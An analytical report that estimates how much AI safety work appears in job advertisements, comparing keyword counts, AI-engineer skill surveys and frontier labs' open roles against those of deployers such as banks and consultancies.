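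Bittle's search paired each ethics word with AI, so most of its matches should concern AI. But it would miss an ad for someone to test a hiring model for bias against older applicants if the ad used none of those pairs. The longer list could catch that ad through the word "bias", but it could also catch an ad for a data engineer who must follow the company's privacy policy. So some of the extra ads are for real safety work that the short lists missed, and others are for ordinary jobs that include a compliance duty.

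General terms can also become more common for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, Magrini found that demand for "trustworthiness" in AI ads had risen by more than 6,000% since early 2022. The median advertised salary in those ads rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025, which Magrini takes as a sign that employers pay a premium for the skill. But the word may instead have changed meaning, from mostly describing honest applicants for ordinary jobs in 2022 to more often describing the AI systems that highly paid engineers build by 2025.

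"Stakeholder engagement", one of the governance examples, could cause a similar problem. Magrini found that demand for cross-functional collaboration in AI ads nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025 and more than doubled again by the fourth, and demand for stakeholder management followed a similar pattern. If someone extended the Purdue and Georgetown search to 2025, the governance share could rise sharply just because employers wanted engineers who work well with other departments.

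The OECD study partly addressed this problem in its count of AI ads by not counting an ad that listed only a single generic skill. O'Kane explains that the rule guards against employers who add AI skills because AI is fashionable. The same rule could work for ethics and governance. "Compliance" would count only if the ad also contained a specific term such as "AI governance" or "algorithmic bias". This would remove many false matches, but also some real ones from employers who describe the work in general terms.

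### Correcting for false matches

If researchers know how often a search makes mistakes, they can correct its result. They need two error measures. Sensitivity is the share of relevant ads that the search finds. Specificity is the share of irrelevant ads that it correctly leaves out. Epidemiologists use the same measures to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, with this formula:

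true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As an invented example, suppose a search flags 10% of AI ads as ethics or governance ads, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92. The true share is then (0.10 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%.

The correction is so large because irrelevant ads far outnumber relevant ones. Out of 10,000 AI ads, about 244 are relevant, and the search finds 220 of them. It also wrongly flags 8% of the other 9,756, or about 780, so fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 ads it flags are relevant.

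Small changes in specificity make a big difference. With 10% observed and a sensitivity of 0.90 throughout, the invented example gives these results:

| Specificity | True share |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 2.4% |
| 0.94 | 4.8% |
| 0.96 | 7.0% |
| 0.98 | 9.1% |
| 1.00 | 11.1% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 0.60 instead of 0.90, with specificity still at 0.92, the true share would rise only from 2.4% to 3.8%.

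Wiese and colleagues checked samples of ads while refining their keywords, but they don't report the sensitivity or specificity of the final search. Its specificity in 2018 must have been at least about 0.94, because it flagged only 6% of ads that year and nearly all ads are irrelevant, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 6% of the irrelevant ones. If specificity was still that high in 2023, and sensitivity was 0.90, the true share in 2023 was at least 4.8%.

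That minimum is uncertain because specificity may have fallen as job ads became longer and AI skills spread to jobs that already had compliance duties. Someone could settle this by reading a few hundred flagged ads and a larger sample of unflagged ones. The readers would first have to agree on which jobs are relevant, including whether to count a bank employee who checks credit models for errors but not for unfairness.

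### Finance comes first, mainly because of governance

Wiese and colleagues report that demand for both kinds of skill is highest in finance and insurance, followed by information, which includes software publishers and media companies. The percentages below are shares of all ads in each industry, including ads for jobs unrelated to AI.

| Industry | Ethics, 2018 | Ethics, 2023 | Governance, 2018 | Governance, 2023 |
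|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.26% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| Information | 0.35% | 0.63% | 0.29% | 0.53% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.24% | 0.54% | 0.27% | 0.49% |
| Manufacturing | 0.24% | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.30% |

Finance had a clear lead in governance every year from 2018 to 2023. Its lead in ethics is small and recent. The information sector was ahead until 2020, and professional services came first in 2022 with 0.71%.

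Finance stands out more given that a smaller share of its ads mention AI skills. In 2024, AI skills appeared in 7.8% of information ads but only 3.3% of finance ads, according to Stanford HAI. If the ratio was similar in 2023, an AI ad in finance was three to four times as likely to ask for a governance skill as one in information.

False matches probably account for part of this lead, because "risk management" and "compliance" were common terms in finance long before banks used much AI. But finance also stood out in Indeed's count, which relied on explicit terms such as "responsible AI". So finance employers do seem to ask for this work unusually often, though the Purdue and Georgetown figures may overstate the gap.

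The results by occupation raise the same doubt. In 2023, ethics skills appeared in 4.95% of ads for computer and information research scientists, the highest share of any occupation, followed by computer systems managers (2.70%), data scientists (2.69%), database architects (2.51%) and a mixed group of financial specialists (2.27%). For governance skills, financial specialists ranked first and financial risk specialists second. In the accepted manuscript, the governance table has the same five percentages as the ethics table, almost certainly because of a copying error. The text confirms the top ethics figure, so the governance percentages are the doubtful ones.

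The figure for data scientists is surprisingly low. Georgetown's later classifier labelled 52% of data scientist ads as AI development, and a search with 72 AI keywords would probably have included at least that many. If so, no more than about 5% of AI ads for data scientists asked for ethics skills, roughly half the 10% average for all AI ads. Many of the AI ads that asked for ethics skills must therefore be for other occupations, probably including some that involve a lot of privacy or compliance work and little AI.

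The finance result is the most useful part of the study for comparing labs with deployers, because banks and insurers mostly use AI in their own business and don't sell general-purpose models. However, the study doesn't break down the ads by employer. Frontier labs would fall under information or professional services, along with thousands of software companies and consultancies, so the industry shares can't show how many ads came from labs.

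## Job ads for engineers who build AI applications and agents

AI engineers build applications and agents on existing models, usually without training the models. They work mostly for deployers, vendors and consultancies, so their job ads give a closer view of safety work outside the labs than industry-wide totals do. Of the several analysts who have counted the skills in these ads, only one reported a figure for safety, 1.2% of ads. Evaluation came up far more often in some samples, in as many as 61% of ads, but most of it appears to be quality evaluation.

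### Two small samples with high counts for evaluation

The 61% comes from *So You Want to Be an AI Engineer?*, an article from the venture capital firm Heavybit. *So You Want to Be an AI Engineer?* uses 31 job ads scraped from 21 companies to find out what the job involves. Heavybit shares the raw data, but the article doesn't give the cities, job sites or dates of the ads.

Agents appeared in 22 of the 31 ads (71%) and "evals" (evaluations) in 19 (61%). Even in a random sample of this size, 19 ads would be consistent with a true share from about 44% to 76%. Heavybit doesn't describe its sample as random, and some of the ads came from the same company.

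Heavybit doesn't report how many ads mention safety, red-teaming or guardrails, and 31 ads would be too few to measure this. If 2% of all AI engineer ads mentioned red-teaming, a random sample of 31 would include none of them more than half the time.

The article is more useful for its examples of who is hiring, which include the law firm Morrison & Foerster, the banks JPMorgan and Capital One, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI and Anthropic hire people for similar work under ordinary engineering titles and don't use the title "AI Engineer" on their career pages, so a search for that title will miss most of the jobs these two labs advertise.

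*The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now*, published by the data science site KDnuggets in October 2026, cites a similar result from a larger sample. In an analysis of 390 AI engineer ads from 2026, 56% mentioned AI evaluation and 50% mentioned agents. KDnuggets doesn't name the analysts or say where the ads came from, but the sample is large enough that chance would move the 56% by only about five points either way.

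### Grigorev's ads from five cities

Alexey Grigorev, who teaches a course for AI engineers, has built a larger collection. *What Is an AI Engineer in 2026?* (Grigorev, 2026) describes more than 1,500 ads from Los Angeles, New York, London, Amsterdam, Berlin and other cities, scraped over three months. Some had other job titles but still involved AI work.

Grigorev and Kuka (2026), in *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026*, published results in March for "AI Engineer" ads from the five named cities. The ads came from one large tech job site, which they don't name. They had a language model sort 889 of the ads into three types of role:

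| Type of role | Share | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | About 70% | Building applications and agents on language models, and evaluating them |
| AI-support | About 28.5% | Running the infrastructure, data pipelines and monitoring tools behind them |
| Traditional machine learning | Under 2% | Training conventional models |

Nearly all these engineers work on or around models that someone else trained. Grigorev and Kuka define an AI engineer as someone who owns the "design, evaluation, and production operation" of systems built on such models. They list "evaluation and guardrails" among the core responsibilities, as ways of ensuring quality. They place security and compliance requirements lower, among duties that only some roles include.

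Yet Grigorev and Kuka give a figure of only 4.5% for evaluation, compared with 14.4% for agents. They list evaluation with model training among traditional machine-learning skills, so the 4.5% probably covers testing a trained model but not a finished application. It may not be a share of ads, because they give some figures as shares of roles and others as shares of all skill mentions. They give no percentage for guardrails.

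### The one count of safety skills

*AI Engineer Job Outlook 2026* (Magnet, 2026) analyses 903 US ads from the job site Glassdoor. 365 Data Science, the online course company Magnet wrote the article for, removed duplicates and extracted keywords from each ad. The article is dated April 2026, but some passages and charts still refer to the 2025 outlook, so the ads may be older than the title suggests.

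Magnet reports "AI Safety & Security" in 1.2% of the ads, AI ethics in 2.2%, model evaluation in 5.5% and agents in 10.6%. The safety category includes resistance to attacks, secure deployment and misuse prevention.

The safety figure amounts to about 11 ads. With so few, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, even if the sample represents the US market well. The figure is close to the 1% of US AI ads in which Indeed found responsible-AI terms, so AI engineer ads don't seem to mention safety more often than other AI ads.

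The 11 ads could be dedicated safety roles, ordinary engineering jobs with one line about secure deployment, or a mixture. Job sites don't clearly separate these roles. For example, aijobs.net lists an *AI Safety Specialist (AI Engineering)* job under both "AI Safety Specialist" and "AI Engineer". The ad lists red-teaming, guardrails and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on models). A dataset built from categories like these would count a dedicated safety role as an AI engineering job that involves safety skills.

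### The InterviewStack.io counts

The largest samples come from InterviewStack.io, a job board that also offers interview practice. *AI Engineer Skills Companies Want in 2026* (Gnana, 2026) covers all 3,449 AI engineer ads active on the board in May 2026. The United States accounted for 36% of them, India for 13%, and the United Kingdom and Canada for 5% each. Software extracted the skills from each description and merged synonyms such as "gen ai" and "generative ai".

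Monitoring appeared in 31% of the ads, A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on real users) in 24%, and observability (the ability to trace what a running system is doing) in 19%. Gnana lists about 50 skills, but evaluation, red-teaming, guardrails and safety are not among them.

Evaluation and guardrails may be missing from Gnana's May list because the list is incomplete, not because employers rarely ask for them. The InterviewStack team's *AI Engineer in 2026* (2026) covers 4,155 ads active on the same board in June, and reports agents in 47.3% of them and prompt engineering in 27.8%. Neither skill appears in Gnana's list. Employers can't have started asking for agents in nearly half of all ads within a month, so the May list must have left that skill out.

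Other figures also changed too much for a single month. Machine learning rose from 38% to 58.9% of ads, and senior roles (not counting staff-level ones) rose from 22% to 65.6%. The board must have changed how it sorts ads. The June analysis has no figure for safety or evaluation either.

Most of these counts come from people who sell courses or help candidates prepare for interviews. These people are trying to tell candidates what to study, which may be why they report programming languages and frameworks in such detail and say so little about safety.

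### Overlap between the samples

The two InterviewStack.io samples must overlap, because any ad that stayed open from the May count to the June count would be in both. Adding them to get 7,604 ads would count many jobs twice. Grigorev's figures probably overlap too, since the 889 sorted ads seem to belong to the larger collection of more than 1,500, which later grew to 1,765, according to SourcePulse's *ai-engineering-field-guide*. All these figures are best treated as repeated counts of two collections.

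The other samples may share some ads too. For instance, the start-up Fieldguide advertised for an "AI Engineer, Quality" on the job board of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the job site Jobgether then reposted the ad. Jobgether is also among the top "employers" in Gnana's count, with 35 ads, because it posts jobs for other companies. Gnana's employer totals also include each location of a job as a separate ad, so the 97 ads from the consultancy PwC may represent far fewer distinct roles.

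No one has published a comparison that would show how many ads the collections share. Even with no overlap at all, their results would be hard to combine:

| Analysis | Ads | Source and date | Agents | Evaluation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavybit | 31 | Sites and dates not given | 71% | 61% | Not reported |
| KDnuggets | 390 | Source not named, 2026 | 50% | 56% | Not reported |
| Grigorev and Kuka | 889 | One tech job site, five cities, published March 2026 | 14.4% | 4.5% | Not reported |
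| Magnet | 903 | Glassdoor, United States, published April 2026 | 10.6% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Gnana | 3,449 | InterviewStack.io, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| InterviewStack team | 4,155 | InterviewStack.io, June 2026 | 47.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

The evaluation figures fall into two groups, near 60% and near 5%. Part of the difference must come from the search terms. An ad asking for someone to "build evals for our support agent" matches a search for "evals" but may not match "model evaluation", the skill that Magnet counted.

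The samples also contain different kinds of job. PyTorch, a toolkit for training models, appeared in 37.7% of Magnet's ads but only 16% of Heavybit's, so Magnet's sample probably includes more jobs that involve training models. The title "AI engineer" has been ambiguous for years. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) cites a study of Dutch ads from 2018 to 2021, which found that employers used the title for three distinct jobs, one focused on modelling, one on software, and one combining the two.

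### Prompt-engineer ads

That ambiguity led Vu and Oppenlaender to leave AI engineers out of their study. They searched LinkedIn in 60 countries on 7 April 2025 for ads with "prompt engineer" or one of four older data and machine-learning titles. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the words in each pair of ads, leaving about 20,660 of roughly 34,000 records. Only 72 of the remaining ads were for prompt engineers, whose main task is to write and refine the instructions given to a language model.

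A language model extracted the skills from each ad, and the researchers grouped similar skills into 12 technical clusters. None of the 12 is about safety, red-teaming or evaluation. Despite its name, the "Agile & Testing" cluster, which makes up 18.7% of the technical skills in prompt-engineer ads, consists mostly of prompt engineering (47 mentions). The only kind of testing among its five most common skills is A/B testing (3 mentions).

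The study therefore can't serve as a comparison for safety skills. It also doesn't show that employers never asked prompt engineers for them, because it has only 12 clusters for every technical skill in more than 20,000 ads, and a rare skill such as red-teaming would end up inside a larger group.

Vu and Oppenlaender's introduction includes an example of what such a count can miss. In July 2024, the AI Safety Institute, a UK government body, advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" at £65,000 to £135,000. The engineer would join its evaluations team and draw out the capabilities of advanced AI systems, which is how evaluators find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. This is safety evaluation, but the job title doesn't show it, and the skills the ad required, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, are also useful for building a sales chatbot.

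### Four kinds of duty in real ads

To find safety work in these ads, someone has to look at what each duty is meant to find or prevent. Suppose a pharmacy builds an agent that answers customers' questions and reorders their prescriptions. Four kinds of work could help keep it under control:

- **Quality evaluation** measures how often the agent reorders the wrong item or misreads a question.
- **Security testing** checks whether an attacker can get at data or actions that should be off limits. The attacker might try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an uploaded letter.
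- **Safety evaluation** checks whether the agent gives dangerous advice, helps a customer misuse a drug or places orders that it has instructions not to place.
- **AI governance** decides who approves the agent for use, what records the pharmacy keeps and who can switch it off.

Real ads combine these duties in different ways. The Fieldguide job involves testing agents that carry out audit work, and its listed duties concern effectiveness, consistency, speed and cost. On aijobs.net, which condenses each ad into short task phrases, one *AI Engineer* ad lists only quality work, including a way of scoring hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Another *AI Engineer* ad, with a salary of $160,000, combines evaluation with guardrails and compliance. A third involves working with editorial teams, apparently at a publisher. An ad for an *AI Engineer - Responsible AI* has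 the fullest list of safety duties.

| Phrase | Ad | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Develop scoring systems for hallucination root cause analysis" | Quality-only ad | Quality evaluation | It looks for the causes of false answers |
| "Set up automated regression testing" | $160,000 ad | Quality evaluation | It checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work |
| "Design guardrails and monitoring systems that catch quality regressions" | Fieldguide | Quality evaluation | The guardrails stop poor work from reaching customers |
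| "Implement context aware attack detection and guardrails" | Responsible AI ad | Security testing | The guardrails stop attackers |
| "Design LLM jailbreak attacks and defenses" | Responsible AI ad | Safety evaluation | A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules |
| "Create automated LLM safety evaluation protocols" | Responsible AI ad | Safety evaluation | The phrase names the work directly |
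| "Implement guardrails for responsible AI" | Publisher's ad | Safety evaluation, loosely | The engineer limits harmful output but may not test for it |
| "Develop safety and compliance systems" | $160,000 ad | AI governance, probably | "Compliance" points to rules and records, but the phrase is vague |

Some of these choices are debatable. A jailbreak that makes the pharmacy's agent explain how to misuse a drug is a safety problem, but one that makes it reveal another customer's address is also a security problem. The Responsible AI ad also includes running an automated red-teaming platform, which could test for both kinds of jailbreak.

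"Guardrails" is a particularly unreliable search term. Four of the five ads use the word, and in the table it covers protection against poor work, attackers and harmful output. A count of ads that mention guardrails would mix all three.

### Why a count of evals doesn't measure safety staffing

All five of these engineering ads mention evaluation, so a search for "evals" would find them all and they would all count toward a figure like Heavybit's 61%, but only the Responsible AI ad clearly asks for safety tests. The five ads were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each type is.

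Heavybit seems to have quality in mind when it describes AI engineers as software engineers who know how to "wrangle accuracy out of a stochastic compute stack". That means getting correct answers from software that doesn't always give the same output.

Magnet's figures allow a firmer test because they come from a single set of ads. Of the 903 ads, about 50 mentioned model evaluation and about 11 mentioned AI safety and security. Even if all 11 safety ads also mentioned evaluation, at least 39 or so of the evaluation ads (78%) contained no safety or security term that Magnet's search recognised. If the 20 or so ads that mentioned AI ethics were all among those 39, at least 19 or so evaluation ads would still contain no recognised safety, security or ethics term.

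Some of those ads may describe safety tests in words the search missed, but the word "evaluation" alone is a poor indicator of safety work in this sample.

A count of ads that mention evals also doesn't measure how much time the work takes. One engineer might spend a few hours before each release running tests that a colleague wrote, while another might spend the whole week trying to break an agent, and each job counts as one ad. Heavybit's 19 ads therefore can't be converted into even a rough number of safety staff.

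### Is quality testing safety work?

This approach arguably defines safety work too narrowly, because in many applications a wrong answer is itself harmful. If the pharmacy's agent confuses two drugs with similar names, a customer could be poisoned without any attack or misuse. The engineer who measures how often that happens would describe the work as quality evaluation, but it may prevent more injuries than a red team would.

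Practitioners also tend to treat evaluation and guardrails as part of building an application properly. In *What 300+ Engineers from Netflix, Amazon, and Instacart Asked About AI Engineering*, hugobowne lists three things that teams with reliable applications invest in: careful prompts, systematic evaluation and testing, and automatic checks on outputs. The illustration in *Meet the New Breed of GenAI Application Engineers* labels guardrails and evals as building blocks, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. If employers share this view, they may leave guardrails out of an ad, just as the InterviewStack team thinks they leave out AI coding tools.

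Grigorev gives an example of this kind of work at a deployer, the online fashion retailer Zalando. Its engineers were due to speak at a February 2026 meetup about an internal support agent they had built with guardrails. The agent helps sort incidents and answers colleagues' questions. Building guardrails is safety work in the broad sense, whether or not the engineers' job ads mentioned it.

Deployers also control things that a lab can't, such as which customer records an agent can open and how large a payment it can make. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that safety is a shared responsibility, in which developers should make AI safe by design and deployers should have governance, access controls and monitoring in place before it goes live. Cisco cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic AI access controls.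 That suggests ordinary controls matter, but the figure would mean more alongside the rate for organisations without an incident. If that rate were almost as high, missing controls would explain very little.

Quality testing can prevent a lot of harm, but it has limits that matter for staffing. It usually measures an application's performance on typical requests, while an attacker looks for the rare request that fails. If an agent resists a certain kind of attack 199 times out of 200, its 99.5% success rate would look excellent on a quality dashboard. But an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

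Tests can also miss the same problems that the people who write them overlook. tianpan.co's *The Three Tastes of an AI Engineer* (2026) describes a team whose dashboard looked fine while users got worse answers for two months. The person who wrote the prompt had also written the tests, and had chosen cases that the prompt already handled well. The same could happen with safety if the engineer who builds an agent is the only one who tests it. The article's example of a good test suite includes adversarial inputs, which are requests designed to make the system fail. One set of evals can therefore cover both quality and safety if someone thinks to include such inputs.

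"Monitoring" is similarly ambiguous. In Gnana's count, 31% of ads mention it, but the word could mean watching for harmful actions by an agent or only checking that a server is running.

A reasonable rule is to count a quality test as safety work when the failure it checks for could seriously hurt someone. Testing whether a medical assistant gives the right dose would count, but testing a marketing tool for house style would not. This rule would probably put the share of AI engineer ads with some safety duty well above Magnet's 1.2% and well below Heavybit's 61%, though nobody has measured where in that range it falls.

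### The counts that are missing

None of the analyses reports how many AI engineer ads mention red-teaming, guardrails or prompt injection, or compares safety terms in labs' ads with those in deployers' ads. The only safety figure, Magnet's 1.2%, covers all employers together.

The lists of employers show that these samples contain few ads from labs. Mistral AI is the only frontier lab among the top 20 employers in Gnana's sample, with 16 of the 3,449 ads, or about 0.5%. PwC, Accenture, Capco and Booz Allen Hamilton together have more than 150. Low safety figures in these samples therefore mostly reflect deployers and the firms that serve them, but without a matching figure for labs, they can't show that deployers do less safety work than labs.

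A fair comparison would have to select ads without relying on the title "AI Engineer". Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita's classifier, which doesn't use titles, could do this for the United States. It could place an engineer at Anthropic and one at JPMorgan in the same group. Researchers would still need to add the governance and compliance jobs that the classifier leaves out.

The next step would be to remove duplicates and company descriptions, then have at least two people sort the duties in each ad into the four groups and record which jobs are dedicated safety roles. They would need the full text of the ads, because SourcePulse's totals for Grigorev's collection average about three responsibilities per ad, and a summary that short could easily omit a single line about guardrails.

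The sample would need to be fairly large because safety duties are rare. If 1% of deployers' ads and 3% of labs' ads listed red-teaming, researchers would need about 770 ads from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deployers post more than enough ads for that. For labs, it may be simpler to read every open engineering ad.

Finally, the researchers should count employers as well as ads. A bank with 200 ads for AI engineers may need only one red team to test everything they build, so a safety share of 1% could mean that the bank has a team in place. A hundred smaller companies could also post 200 ads in total and have no testers at all. People in other jobs may also do some of the testing. Cisco lists AI security among five skills that recur in cybersecurity ads that ask for AI skills. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and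 Hutcheson, 2026) points out that labs advertise for engineers who install AI inside customers' companies.

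## Open roles at the frontier labs

Samples of AI engineer ads contain few jobs at frontier labs. But the labs list their open roles on their career pages, and several analysts have sorted those roles by type of work. The analysts agree that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise more sales roles than research roles. Their results for safety are much harder to compare because each analyst defines safety work differently. In a single list of Anthropic's open roles from March 2026, safety's share could range from 3% to 15%, depending on the definition.

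### Sales comes first

Denain and Hutcheson analysed the leading labs' open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its share had grown quickly over the previous year. The category includes technical jobs that help customers adopt AI.

| Type of role | Anthropic, March 2026 | A year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 | A year earlier |
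|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 31% | 17% | 28% | 18% |
| Customer adoption (part of the row above) | 11% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| Research | 12% | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |

Denain and Hutcheson don't report what share of jobs are in safety. The research share can't substitute for it, because a lab may put safety jobs under research, engineering, policy or security, and most research jobs have other purposes, such as making models more capable.

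Growth in sales postings also lowers safety's share of openings. At Anthropic, non-sales jobs fell from 83% to 69% of all openings in a year. Even if safety had kept the same share of non-sales jobs, its share of all openings would have fallen by about a sixth.

### How the definition changes the count

Anthropic's list of open roles, *Join our team*, had about 410 titles in early March 2026. The sales group had 128 of them, or 31%, which matches Denain and Hutcheson's figure.

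The safety jobs were spread across five parts of the company. Fourteen were in Safeguards, the group that looks for harmful uses of Anthropic's models and tries to prevent them. Others were in research, product management, legal and technical programme management. The total depends on how many of these a researcher includes:

| Ads counted as safety work | Number | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
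| Safeguards group only | 14 | 3% |
| Plus other jobs with "safety" or "Safeguards" in the title | 24 | 6% |
| Plus alignment, interpretability, honesty and the Frontier Red Team | 35 | 9% |
| Plus all security and IT jobs | 62 | 15% |

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and the Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The count of 35 leaves out four borderline ads: two for research on AI's effects on society, one for model evaluations and one for a fellowship in AI security. It includes three "expressions of interest", which employers often use to collect names before they have a definite vacancy.

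The definition of safety work also affects the trend. Across all groups, Anthropic's safety ads rose only from 35 in March to 37 in late April and stayed at about 8.5% of its whole list, which grew by about 7%. Ads in the Safeguards group rose 43%, to 20, while safety ads in other groups fell from 21 to 17. Counting only the Safeguards group would therefore suggest that safety hiring was speeding up.

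### The analysis of 708 roles

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* compares job openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, apparently from around the end of 2025. Its author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read and sort the ads. Anthropic had the most safety openings, including machine-learning engineers for its Safeguards team. The author saw some safety hiring at DeepMind but nothing noteworthy, and described OpenAI's as "traditional security, not AI safety". The article doesn't give the number of safety ads for any lab.

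The article's categories make this result hard to interpret. It counts alignment and interpretability as research, and groups AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering. Trust and safety teams work against abuse by users, such as fraud or child exploitation. The safety group therefore includes an engineer who protects the company's servers but not a researcher who studies whether a model deceives its users.

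Applying the same rules to Anthropic's March list would remove six alignment and interpretability ads and add up to 27 security and IT ads. The safety count would rise from 35 to as many as 56, nearly half of them for security or IT. The effect on OpenAI's result could be just as large, because any alignment ads there would have counted as research.

The author did look for such ads and reported that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't hiring publicly, but later data cast doubt on this. *OpenAI hiring trends*, from FirstIn, a site that archives job ads, includes an ad for "Researcher, Alignment" that was open on 21 August 2026 and had first appeared two years earlier. Unless OpenAI took the ad down for a time, it was public when the author collected the data.

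Even the sales figures depend on definitions. The 708-role analysis, which counts marketing as sales, put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A few months later, Denain and Hutcheson put the shares at 31% and 28%. Adding the marketing jobs on Anthropic's March list raises its share from 31% to 37%, which would explain most of the gap for that company.

### A later count with a separate safety category

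*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous tracker from May 2026, separates "Safety & Alignment" from "Trust & Safety". It covers 3,156 roles at 25 companies, some of which, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, don't develop frontier models.

| Lab | Safety and alignment | Trust and safety | All open roles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | 48 | About 430 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 58 | About 670 |
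| Google DeepMind | 6 | Not reported | About 67 |

The last column comes from the percentages in the tracker. For example, OpenAI's 195 sales roles made up 29% of its ads, which implies a total of about 670.

Anthropic had three times as many safety and alignment ads as DeepMind, but they made up only 4% of its openings, compared with 9% at DeepMind. DeepMind's share was higher because it had fewer openings overall. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, as Denain and Hutcheson note, so DeepMind advertises almost no sales jobs.

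The tracker's count of 48 trust and safety ads at Anthropic is surprisingly high, since Anthropic's own list had only 20 ads in the Safeguards group in late April. The tracker doesn't explain how it sorted the ads, but it probably counted security jobs as trust and safety. Anthropic's late-April list had 37 safety ads by the broader count and 24 in security and IT. The total of 61 is close to the 66 in the tracker's two categories combined.

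The tracker combines both categories with 25 legal and compliance jobs to get a "compliance cluster" of 91 roles, or 21% of Anthropic's openings. It presents this as evidence that Anthropic hires for safety in order to sell to large companies and governments. That may be part of the reason, but job ads can't show it, and the 21% includes lawyers who may spend their time on data-centre contracts.

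### Specialist safety job boards

Some job boards select safety roles by hand, so they can include relevant jobs in any department. The best known belongs to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. In November 2026 the board listed 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI.

These counts partly reflect what the editors think of each company. 80,000 Hours tells readers to take a safety job at a frontier lab only if they have a confident case for its impact. It has been more critical of OpenAI. In March 2026, when it listed 30 OpenAI roles, it cited concerns about the company's safety record and said it recommended almost none of the company's jobs. If the editors apply a stricter test to OpenAI, the gap between 39 and 28 may reflect their standards more than the two companies' hiring.

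In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported that safety-relevant ads had fallen at OpenAI and risen at Google DeepMind over the previous year. It gave no numbers for either lab, and warned that 80,000 Hours' choices about which jobs to include probably affected the trends. By November 2026 the organization's job board had the same number of roles for both labs, so the 2025 report is a poor guide to the current position.

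Weronika (2026), an Astra fellow, studied the skills that AI safety employers want by analysing 3,654 ads that the board carried between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) posted 645 of them, or 18%, including 253 from Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute posted 215.

The board tagged 48.7% of the labs' ads with information security, 39.2% with software engineering and 37.1% with research, and an ad could have more than one tag. Only about 12% of the board's other 3,009 ads had the security tag, so combining safety with security raises the labs' figures much more than those of universities or nonprofits.

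Some of this security work reduces the danger from AI. Criminals who stole a powerful model could remove its safeguards, so an engineer who protects the model's files helps prevent harm. But companies of all kinds need people to protect their laptops and payroll systems, and the tag covers both kinds of work without distinguishing them.

The archive can't be used to compare labs with deployers reliably. 80,000 Hours chooses jobs that could help reduce the largest risks from AI, so a bank's ad for someone to test its customer assistant would rarely be included. More than half of the ads also came from organisations that Weronika didn't classify. Many of these are small companies, and some could be deployers.

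Other boards apply looser or narrower rules. AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* listed 237 roles in May 2026, including a data-platform engineer at Scale AI and an infrastructure job at xAI that seems mainly meant to improve models' performance. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) instead counted all 69 roles open in June at eight organisations that specialise in AI safety. It kept Anthropic separate because most jobs there aren't safety work. This method avoids hand-picking jobs, but it includes an office manager job at a safety nonprofit and leaves out every safety research job at a lab.

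### What the ads ask for

Many of the labs' technical safety jobs combine research, engineering and testing. In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* to make AI agents less likely to take harmful actions. The researcher would study real incidents, turn them into tests and training data, and help train models to avoid the same mistakes. OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity, and doesn't ask for previous experience in safety.

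Red-team ads put more weight on attacks and expert judgement. In an August 2026 ad for a cybersecurity specialist, OpenAI wanted someone to test what its models can do for an attacker and how well its safeguards work. Applicants could come from cybersecurity or model evaluation, provided they knew enough about the other field to work in both.

Safeguards engineers work on systems that are already in use. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* role involves training models to detect harmful behaviour. A bank's fraud team does similar work when it trains software to flag suspicious payments, and a deployer could hire someone with the same skills.

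Other safety jobs at Anthropic need specialist knowledge that few deployers would look for. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's ads for analysts to help stop its models from assisting anyone in building a weapon. Anthropic's March job list already included a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, a biological safety scientist and an investigator of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, although the article presents this hiring as a new direction in July 2026.

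Jobs labeled as safety also include communications work. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, open in October 2026, is for a writer who would explain the company's safety work to outsiders. The editor would work mainly on system cards, in which OpenAI describes how it tested a model before release, what safeguards it added and what remains uncertain. The job pays $220,000 to $245,000 plus equity.

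OpenAI lists this job under Marketing, although the editor would work in its Safety Systems team. A count of safety jobs by department would miss it, while a keyword search would find "evaluations", "safeguards" and "red teaming" in the first paragraph. It is a borderline safety role because the editor wouldn't test models or build safeguards, but outside experts need accurate system cards to judge whether the testing was good enough.

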